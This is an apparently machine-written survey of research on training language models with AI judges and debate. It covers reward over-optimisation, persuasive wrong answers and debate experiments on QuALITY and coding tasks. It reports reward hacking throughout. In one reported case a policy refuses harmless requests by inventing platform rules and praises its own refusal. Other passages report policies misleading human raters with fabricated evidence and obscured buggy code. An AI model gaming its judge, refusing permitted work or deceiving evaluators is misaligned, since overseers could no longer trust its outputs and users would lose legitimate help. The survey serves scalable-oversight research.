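Light optimisation pressure helps because it mostly removes plainly wrong answers. Among the answers that remain, right ones start out 25 times as common as persuasive wrong ones. But the persuasive wrong answers receive 0.18 more reward, so training multiplies their odds relative to right answers by exp(0.18/β), which is about 6 at β = 0.1, 37 at β = 0.05 and 8,100 at β = 0.02. The judge's acceptance rate rises throughout the table, so it doesn't show when stronger pressure starts to do harm.

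Before training, the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 13.5% of wrong ones, so *J*, the difference between these rates, is about 0.66. As the plainly wrong answers disappear, the wrong answers that remain are mostly persuasive, so the false positive rate (FPR) rises even though the judge has not changed. Proposer accuracy peaks when FPR reaches 80% and *J* is zero, near β = 0.2. Beyond that point *J* is negative and accuracy falls.

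If a critic's objections cut the judge's acceptance rate to 75% for right answers, 5% for plainly wrong ones and 60% for persuasive wrong ones, the judge's initial accuracy barely changes, from 83.2% to 83.9%. But right answers now receive the highest average reward, so after training, proposer accuracy is 99% at β = 0.1 and approaches 100% as β falls.

Which kind of answer the judge accepts most often matters more here than the judge's average accuracy. A clumsier critic might cut acceptance of right answers to 65% and of persuasive wrong answers to 60%, while leaving acceptance of plainly wrong answers at 10%. The judge would then be right only 76.5% of the time at the start of training, worse than with no critic, but training at β = 0.02 would still produce a policy that is right 99.7% of the time. If the judge instead learned to reject every plainly wrong answer, with nothing else changed,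 it would start at 88% accuracy, but the trained policy would be almost always wrong.

The acceptance rates are invented, and the example works only if the critic lowers the rate for persuasive errors much more than the rate for right answers. If it lowered both by the same number of points, persuasive errors would keep their lead. The example also holds the three kinds of answer fixed, whereas a real policy may find new ways to persuade the judge once the critic counters the old ones.

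### Over-optimisation curves

Experiments that predate debate training also showed a rise and fall like the one in the table. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with six billion parameters as a stand-in for human opinion. They treated its scores as the truth (the "gold" reward) and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on those labels and optimised policies against these imperfect copies.

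The gold reward first rose and then fell. With *d* defined as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The first formula peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and falls back to the starting reward at twice that distance. The second peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to the starting reward at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*N* formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then found that it correctly predicted results with 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so their curves bent down later. Policy size hardly mattered, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost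 the same KL divergence.

The two constants correspond roughly to the two kinds of error. Suppose the imperfect score is the gold score *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among answers with an imperfect score of *s*, the average gold score is

$$s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the truth, half of the apparent gain is real. This noise is fixed for each answer, so a policy can select for lucky scores, which it cannot do when verdicts are flipped at random each time. With fixed noise alone, the gold score still never falls as the imperfect score rises, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, and the model keeps rewarding length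 after it stops helping.

The pattern also appears outside reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also describes over-optimisation in methods such as DPO. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation in these methods and may have made it worse, which suggests that the policies could exploit features besides length.

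Gao and colleagues could not say neatly how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a bound. With a KL budget of *K* and a reward model trained on *M* comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true rewards and *p* is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can add nothing to the bound. Doubling the data raises the useful budget by only about 0.7 nats, the unit of KL divergence. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the square-root-of-a-logarithm form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The result concerns reward models fitted to a known number of comparisons. A general-purpose language model that someone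 has simply prompted to act as judge has no obvious *M*, so the formula gives no stopping point for it.

### People as the judges

In all of these studies, a model supplied the ground truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether a policy's gains on an automatic reward also deceive people. They trained one policy to answer questions about long passages from QuALITY and defend its answers, and another to write programs. The QuALITY reward came from either a human preference model fitted to this task or one fitted to general chat. The programming reward depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests. Then 35 freelancers and 10 students judged the outputs, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

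| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The false positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from how the wrong outputs were written. After training, the policy's fabricated evidence was more believable to people, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward instead, correctness rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

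*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later disputed the result after an examination of the code. The reward models for QuALITY were not given the passage, so they could not check answers against it. The training program also cut the passages so short that the policy lacked the information it needed in about 86% to 88% of cases. For programming, it cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the setting with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both the reward model and the policy, used a newer policy model and prompted it to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the cuts and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so the full text accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell during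 training as it had in the original set-up, so the new model or the prompting had removed part of the effect.

Wen replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids, and that Wen's paper doesn't mention the choice. Their rerun weakens the evidence but doesn't show that the effect is absent, because they did not repeat the human study or the other two settings. The rerun does fit the theory that when a judge cannot see what makes an answer right, right and wrong answers receive the same average reward, and the model can learn only from differences in persuasiveness.

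### More convincing answers to school mathematics

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a judge that had all the information it needed. In each round, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics questions from GSM8K, then judged them itself without a reference solution. DPO trained the model to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. Zhou calls this self-play, but no model argued against the answers.

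Zhou's "hidden-anchor audit" compares the judge's pass rate with the proposer's accuracy, which is measured by an exact-match check that is never used in a prompt or a reward. If the pass rate rises and accuracy does not, the pass rate overstates the policy's progress. During training, the pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy *A* follows from the judge's two error rates, where FNR is the share of right answers it rejects:

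$$\text{gap}=(1-A)\,\text{FPR}-A\,\text{FNR}\;\le\;1-A$$

A policy that is usually right leaves little room for inflation. The accuracy of 0.20 was partly due to Zhou's short answer format, which suppressed the policy's reasoning. When the policy could reason at length, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 0.09. The main result therefore describes a policy working at the edge of its ability, where developers would most want a judge's help.

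Because the policy and the judge were the same model, the judge might have grown more lenient as the weights changed. Zhou checked this by scoring the answers with the original, frozen model. Its false positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on a sample of 128 questions, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. They were neatly structured solutions with faulty arithmetic, and their length had not increased.

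Many of the errors also deceived judges that had played no part in training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

The transfer to Llama was modest, but even when all three model families had to agree, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. All three accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their mistakes had been independent. Training with the unanimous verdict as the reward still raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and that of a larger judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%.

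Zhou's control run replaced the judge's verdict with the exact-match check. The judge's overstatement then stayed flat, which suggests that the reward caused the inflation, not DPO. Accuracy rose by only about three points in that run, so even a perfect reward could teach this policy very little with so little training. The flat accuracy under the judge's reward is therefore weak evidence that judge-only training can't improve a policy. The rise in false positives is the stronger finding, though it varied by chance. With a Gemma policy, only three of five runs showed inflation. Zhou found a similar overstatement without any training when a judge picked the best of 16 programs, which is a form of over-fitting by selection.

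### Judges that reason before they score

Zhou's judges made quick assessments of plausibility, and a judge that reasons longer might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general instructions such as writing requests, which have no answer key. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its 0-to-9 scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Each then provided the reward for training policies of four to eight billion parameters.

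With judges that did not reason, every policy eventually earned high rewards from the judge it was trained on and low scores from the gold judge. Larger judges raised the peak in gold-judge scores and delayed the decline, but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

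Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses did not predict which outcome followed. The table shows this agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Judge used for training | Agreement before policy training | Gold judge's final scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring guides from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
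| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |

The 4B judge in the last row agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14B judges did, but the policies trained on its verdicts scored far higher. As in the worked example, average agreement on ordinary answers leaves out the few answers that training will find.

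Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to earn high scores by refusing requests. It claimed that the request broke a platform rule, made up a rule that forbade exactly that request, marked its response as finished, and then added an assessment praising the refusal. For example, it refused to write an essay on habits that lead to success. All 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy. The gold judge gave such answers high marks, even though its instructions already required it to penalise text designed to raise the score, and further changes to the instructions did not help.

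The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of responses on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3. It scored only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts, but a second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs, scored 86.2% on them using similar methods.

Gao and colleagues expected their curves to break down once policies could deliberately manipulate the reward model. This eight-billion-parameter policy found text that manipulates its judge, whether or not it did so deliberately. The result also shows a weakness in using a stronger model as the measure of truth, because the reasoning judges would have looked like a solution if nobody had read the outputs. Training these judges on the gold judge's own reasoning may have given them the same blind spots, so that a policy that learned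 to fool the small judge also learned to fool the large one.

### Early stopping, KL penalties and better judges

If accuracy rises before it falls, developers can stop training near the peak. In the worked example, accuracy peaks at β ≈ 0.2, but the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising beyond that point, so developers cannot locate the peak from the reward curve. To find it, they need some questions with known answers, kept out of the reward as in Zhou's audit. They then have to assume that accuracy on the questions they cannot check peaks at about the same time.

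A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, which should help when right answers start out more common than persuasive errors. If a kind of answer makes up a share *w* of the policy's output, making it all of the output requires a KL divergence of log(1/*w*) nats. In the example, right answers start at 50% and need 0.7 nats, while the persuasive answers start at 2% and need 3.9. With a limit between those values, the policy can switch entirely to right answers but not to persuasive ones. An exploit that starts at one in a million would need 13.8 nats. But on a hard problem the right answer may be rare. If it starts at 1% and persuasive errors start at 10%, switching entirely to the errors takes less divergence than switching to the right answer.

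Experiments give little evidence that the penalty prevents reward hacking. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping, since the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. They warned that this could depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge and a Llama policy, and reward hacking appeared at every weight. A much stronger penalty would eventually prevent it by keeping the policy almost unchanged, but would also prevent most of the learning.

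A better judge helps only if it is more accurate on the answers that training produces. Larger judges only delayed the failure in Liu and colleagues' runs, and relying on agreement among several judges failed in Zhou's because the judges shared weaknesses. Telling the judge to recompute the solution before deciding also did little, leaving a false positive rate of 0.72 on Zhou's sample. Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's reduced the rate to 0.012, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, and this judge could solve about 93% of the problems. When used as a reward in three training runs, a version that solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

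Having the judge commit to its own answer first requires a judge that can do the task and a final answer that a program can match. On programming problems, where Zhou's smallest judge usually got its own solution wrong, this remedy made the inflation slightly worse. Debate is meant for tasks that the judge cannot solve, so it cannot rely on this remedy.

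## Training debaters on reading-comprehension questions

The first experiments on training language models to debate used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Two debaters read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters write or quote, but not the story itself, so that it cannot answer the question alone. Guan and Hou later chose QuALITY for prover–estimator debate.

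### A story the judge cannot read

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming. They hired writers to read a whole story or article, about 5,000 tokens long on average, and write questions with four possible answers. Other readers, with no time limit, checked that each question had one right answer and picked the most tempting wrong answer. Five more people then tried to answer each question with only 45 seconds to search the text. The hard subset consists of the questions that most of these five got wrong, about half of the 6,737. When three new readers took their time over a sample of hard questions, their majority answer was right 89% of the time.

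In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) turned hard questions about science-fiction stories into debates between people, many of them from New York University's debate team. For each question, they kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assigned one to each debater. Debaters could show the judge exact quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In each round, the two debaters together could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

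The judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two formats. They suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for an opponent to matter.

In one debate from a later experiment, for example, the judge must decide whether a family is travelling together because they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets or because they hope to make money. One debater quotes a character who plans to build up a community and have many children. The other quotes the grandfather, who boasts of having made a hundred million dollars. The judge can tell whether a quotation is genuine but cannot see the text around it in the story.

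### Selecting persuasive arguments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made model debaters more persuasive without training them. A debater wrote several versions of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, which like the judge had not seen the story, picked the one it considered most likely to persuade the judge. Debates lasted three rounds, and word limits ensured that the judge read the same amount of text in debate and in consultancy. The table shows how often the judges were right when GPT-4-Turbo argued and each argument was picked from 16 versions.

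| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy, assigned side | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 93% | not tested |

Khan and colleagues then held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. They rated each debater's skill using Elo, which is calculated from wins and losses, as in chess. Stronger debaters were better at defending both right and wrong answers, but the improvement was greater for right answers. As a result, when a debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate if the debater had a higher rating. Arnesen and colleagues later noted that this trend is unclear among the strongest debaters, those at the level of GPT-4.

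Consultants showed the opposite trend, as judges became less accurate when consultants became more persuasive. Part of this decline follows from the design. Because the consultant argues for each answer half the time,

$$\text{judge accuracy}=\tfrac12\,p_{\text{right}}+\tfrac12\,(1-p_{\text{wrong}})$$

where the two probabilities are how often the judge believes a consultant who defends the right answer and one who defends the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues' model judge agreed with their strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. At 90% agreement, the best possible case is a *p*<sub>right</sub> of 1 and a *p*<sub>wrong</sub> of 0.8, which gives an accuracy of only 60%. A debate judge faces no such limit, because agreeing with one debater means rejecting the other. The human judges were harder to win over, and their ten-point advantage in debate is better evidence that the opponent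 helped.

### Anthropic's first training runs

Researchers at Anthropic had already tried in 2023 to train debaters with reinforcement learning. A version of Claude 2 wrote one argument for each of the two answers, without seeing the opposing argument. Each argument's reward was the judge's log-odds for the answer it defended. If the judge gave one answer a probability of 80%, the argument for it received a reward of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and the other argument received −1.4.

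The debater learned to persuade, and later versions beat earlier ones. On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But the researchers were also training the judge on the correct answers, so this gain doesn't show that better debaters helped. When they tested debaters of different strength with the same judge, they found no clear relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy.

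They thought the most likely reason was that the models were not capable enough. The lack of replies is a less convincing explanation, because Arnesen and colleagues later found a positive trend in debates with only one speech per side. The questions may also have contributed. Some were easy, and a judge that saw no arguments was right about 67% of the time, so a good debater had less to add.

### Self-play with a calibrated judge

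Arnesen and colleagues (2024) were the first to report that training models to win debates made a judge more accurate. Their debater was a version of Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, that had been adapted to read texts as long as the stories. They first trained it to imitate about 2,600 speeches from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, then trained it through self-play.

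The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Before fine-tuning, it was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although half of them were defending wrong answers. Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it before using its verdicts as a reward. They trained it on 1,611 transcripts of debates and consultancies, labeled with human judges' verdicts and confidence levels. About 10% of the human verdicts were wrong.

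Even after fine-tuning, the judge's written confidence score was less reliable than the probability it assigned to each debater's name. Arnesen and colleagues used that probability, which was close to calibrated. A calibrated judge is right in about 70% of the verdicts to which it gives 70% confidence. Calibration matters for the reward because an overconfident judge scores nearly every speech close to 0 or 1, which hides small differences in quality. The judge never trained on speeches from the new debaters.

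Each question supplied six pairs of speeches, three for each side, so the debater practised defending the wrong answer as much as the right one. The 1,252 questions produced 7,512 pairs. After a first round of training, the improved debater generated another 7,512. The final model started from the imitation-trained version and learned from both sets.

Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters with the variant of DPO described earlier, scoring each speech by the judge's raw confidence. They also tried using the logarithm of the confidence and its log-odds. On the log-odds scale, raising the judge's confidence from 0.89 to 0.99 counts about six times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, while the two gains count equally on the raw scale. Debaters trained with these alternatives won 67% and 71% of their debates against one trained with standard DPO, but both narrowly lost to the debater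 trained on raw confidence.

### What improved

The debater's win rate against other versions saved during training rose from 31% at the start of self-play to 67% at the end. In direct matches, the final version beat the starting version 82.5% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy separately, in debates between copies of the same version on 433 hard questions not used in training. The judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher with the final debater than with the first (p < 10⁻⁶).

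They compared debate with three forms of consultancy, all using consultants trained to persuade the judge on their own. The figures are averages over all the versions saved during training.

| Format | What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side, wrong half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately; the program combines the two scores | 72% |
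| Double consultancy | Both sides together, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Training made the consultants more persuasive, raising the judge's agreement with them from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve in any of the three forms of consultancy. Excessive agreement cannot explain this result, because a judge that agrees half the time could in principle be right every time. It might explain the result for Khan and colleagues' judge.

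Over the course of training, the number of words the debater quoted from the story almost doubled. The number the consultant quoted fell by 70%, although this decline was barely statistically significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quotations repeated ones from its first, even though it was instructed to present new material.

To see whether the debaters had learned tricks that worked only on one judge, Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge. Across versions of the debater, win rates under GPT-4o and the original judge, GPT-4-Turbo, had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned more than the debaters about the weaknesses of a particular judge. But the two models come from the same developer and may share weaknesses, so the high correlation doesn't rule out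 persuasive tricks that work on both.

A separate set of models, trained to give only one speech per side, also made the judge more accurate as they became better debaters, which partly replicates the main result. In the same experiment, however, stronger single and ensembled consultants also seemed to help the judge, though the trends were too noisy to be significant. The contrast between debate and consultancy is therefore less clear than the main result suggests.

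### Evidence or refutation

Irving and colleagues argued that debate favours honesty because an opponent can expose a lie. When the judge can't see the story, debate can also help in a simpler way, because two debaters looking for the best quotations will supply some of the facts the judge lacks. The judge could become more accurate just by reading more of the story, even if neither debater ever answered the other.

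Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered. When debaters could argue but not quote, the judge became less accurate because lying was easier. When they could only quote, the judge was much more accurate than when they could do both, because the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one.

Replies added little to judge accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues found the judge equally accurate after one speech per side and after two, and Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after only one or two rounds. Judge accuracy under double consultancy, where neither side ever sees the other's case, was within two points of accuracy under debate. In the debate about the travelling family, each side's second speech accuses the other of misreading its quotation. A judge who cannot read the surrounding page has little way to check these accusations, even though they look like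 refutation.

Competition during training may still have mattered. When each side gives only one speech, debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge, and the models differ only in how they were trained. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, though the difference was not significant for the final consultant. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim is easier to notice beside a well-supported one, so debaters have less to gain from making it. If so, having an opponent leads training to reward better arguments, even without rebuttals.

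The quotation checker also protects the judge in a way that few real tasks would allow. A dishonest debater can choose which verified quotations to show but cannot fake them, as with the pixels in Irving and colleagues' experiment with digits. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the checker, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. They also point out that stronger models may know things they cannot quote from any source.

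Hiding the story from the judge may be a poor way to simulate a judge that is less capable than the debaters. Most of these questions could have been answered by a judge that had the story, but a judge that cannot follow a proof gains little from seeing every line. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that when the text was hidden from the judge, debate beat having the judge answer directly, but results were mixed when the judge could see the whole problem.

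### Letting the consultant choose

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval. Such training might sometimes produce a model that argues for falsehoods, so they made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time to test how well the judge would cope with one. This makes consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat, because a judge who hears both sides always hears the case for the right answer, while a judge in consultancy hears it only half the time.

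*Open consultancy* (2024), a post by Fabien Roger, proposes letting the consultant choose its answer and training it to be as convincing as possible. Suppose the judge gives a consultant a score of 0.9 for defending the right answer and 0.8 for defending the wrong one. With assigned sides, the judge believes the consultant in both cases and is right half the time. A consultant that can choose gets a higher score by defending the right answer, so training should lead it to choose that answer every time. A judge whose accuracy is no better than chance with assigned sides could therefore still provide a good reward.

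A reply to Roger's post questions whether the truth would earn the higher score. With no opponent, a capable model can argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational. If the false argument is more convincing, the consultant learns to choose it, which is the failure that judge-only training produced in Zhou's runs.

In another reply, one of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments defends assigning sides as a way to measure how much information each format gives the judge. If a model instead chose its own answer and was right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by always agreeing, without supervising anything. He agrees that when debate is used for training, the verdict should also influence which answer the model chooses.

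Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring the incentive directly, as the difference between what a model earns for defending the true answer and what it earns for defending the false one:

$$\text{agent score difference}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}$$

Each *p* is the probability that the judge gives to the answer the model is defending. In the example above, the difference is log 0.9 − log 0.8, or about 0.12. This is a small advantage for the correct answer, which the judge's 50% accuracy does not show.

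Sudhir and colleagues tried this measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Only the debaters could use a calculator. Arguing for the true answer had the largest advantage under debate. Consultancy did worse than a judge that ignored the consultant, so its poor record is not only a result of measuring accuracy. But the experimenters told the models which answer to defend. Roger made a similar point in a comment on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where models chose their own side but without any training. Finding out whether defending the truth remains the best strategy for a model trained to convince probably requires fine-tuning.

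### The answer the debater would have given

Arnesen and colleagues showed that their debater became more convincing and the judge more accurate, but not that the debater became more truthful. The debater never chose an answer during training, and it earned the same reward for defending a falsehood as for defending the truth equally well. A co-author made this distinction in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, saying that the supervisor can now reach higher accuracy but that the goal is to train models that reach it themselves.

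Arnesen and colleagues measured only once which answers the debater itself would choose. After the imitation stage and before self-play, they let it choose which side to defend, and it picked the right answer 66% of the time. They used this result only to sort the questions by difficulty, and it doesn't show whether self-play changed the debater's choices. The 66% may also understate how well the model would do if asked directly, because it had learned to defend answers rather than find them.

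Still, the debater could probably have learned something from the verdicts. After a debate, the judge was right on 82.5% of the questions where the debater had picked the right side and 65.7% of those where it had picked the wrong one, or about 77% overall. If a model learned to pick the winning side, and the debates otherwise stayed the same, it would be right on about 77% of questions instead of 66%. Training would teach it the wrong answer on the other 23%.

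This estimate depends on a choice between two answers, one of which is always right. When a model writes its own answers, as in the 2026 runs by Kenton and colleagues, both may be wrong. The co-author said in the talk that researchers have hardly explored this problem. The judge still has to prefer one of the two wrong answers, and it is unclear how that preference should move the model towards the truth.

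## How accurate a weak judge's labels are after a debate

Debate can improve on judge-only training only if the critic's text makes the judge's verdicts more accurate. Experimenters can check this before training by having a weaker judge label a strong model's answers right or wrong, then comparing the labels with an answer key. In the hidden-text debates, part of the gain came from quotations the judge could not otherwise have seen. Later experiments removed that advantage by letting the judge read everything the debaters read.

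### When nothing is hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* covered nine sets of questions, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. In three sets, the judge could not see an article that the debaters could read. Five sets had no hidden material and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one used images that everyone could see. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and four models of different strength acted as judges.

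On the five text-only datasets where nothing was hidden from the judge, the effect of debate, compared with letting the judge answer alone, depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 did better after a debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself. The experimenters think that Gemma was too weak to learn from the arguments and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. The results for the other two judges suggest a small benefit or none. Fine-tuning may also have prepared these models to answer questions directly rather than to judge debates.

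A second analysis is closer to training because it looks at the answers the debater itself would choose. Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the right answer to 84% of the questions in the same five sets. When it argued unopposed for its choice, the judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent, they rejected its wrong choices much more often and accepted its right ones somewhat less often, so overall accuracy did not rise. The experimenters assigned the sides, however, and sorted the debates by the answer the model gave when asked directly.

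### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues let the proposer write its own answer and the critic decide whether to agree with it. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge from the same family, on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program is correct if it passes hidden tests. In the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the solver must infer a rule from example grids and reproduce the output grid exactly.

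The judge labelled the answers in four formats. It received the answer alone, as in judge-only training; the answer and the proposer's defence of it (a consultancy in which the model picks its own side); the answer and one critique; or a full debate with further speeches from both sides. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong answers equally.

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
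|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

In the first three pairs, full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points. The other two showed no detectable difference, although the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about three to five points. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt, which raised its score under consultancy and hardly changed its score under debate. The original prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test, which sometimes led it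 to invent bugs in correct programs. The simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format, partly because that judge then wrote more verdicts that the software could not read.

Extra text from the proposer's side does not explain the gain. Adding a second consultant with its own answer did not significantly help the judge in the larger Qwen pair, and it made the judge in the smaller pair less accurate.

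### Which errors the critic removes

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate mostly stops the judge from accepting wrong answers. The table shows the errors of the three judges that improved, as percentages of all their verdicts.

| Pair | Error | Answer alone | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, code | False positive | 17.0 | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| | False negative | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
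| Gemini, puzzles | False positive | 13.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 |
| | False negative | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Opus, puzzles | False positive | 16.0 | 27.7 | 18.5 |
| | False negative | 21.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Debate lowered false positives by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy and barely changed false negatives. Compared with judge-only training, which uses the answer alone, the Opus judge accepted slightly more wrong answers after a debate, and its whole improvement came from rejecting fewer right ones. Opus 4.5 can solve only 29% of these puzzles, and it tended to reject correct solutions that it could not work out itself. The Gemini judge made fewer errors of both kinds, and its false negatives fell more.

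The percentages also make the remaining errors look small, because most answers were right. About 40% of the Opus proposer's answers were wrong, and the judge still accepted nearly half of those after a full debate. The Qwen judge accepted about a third of wrong answers and the Gemini judge about a fifth.

### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairs with two conditions. The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when shown only the answer, and the judge must check the critique instead of repeating it. It is not enough for the critic to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since all five debater models were.

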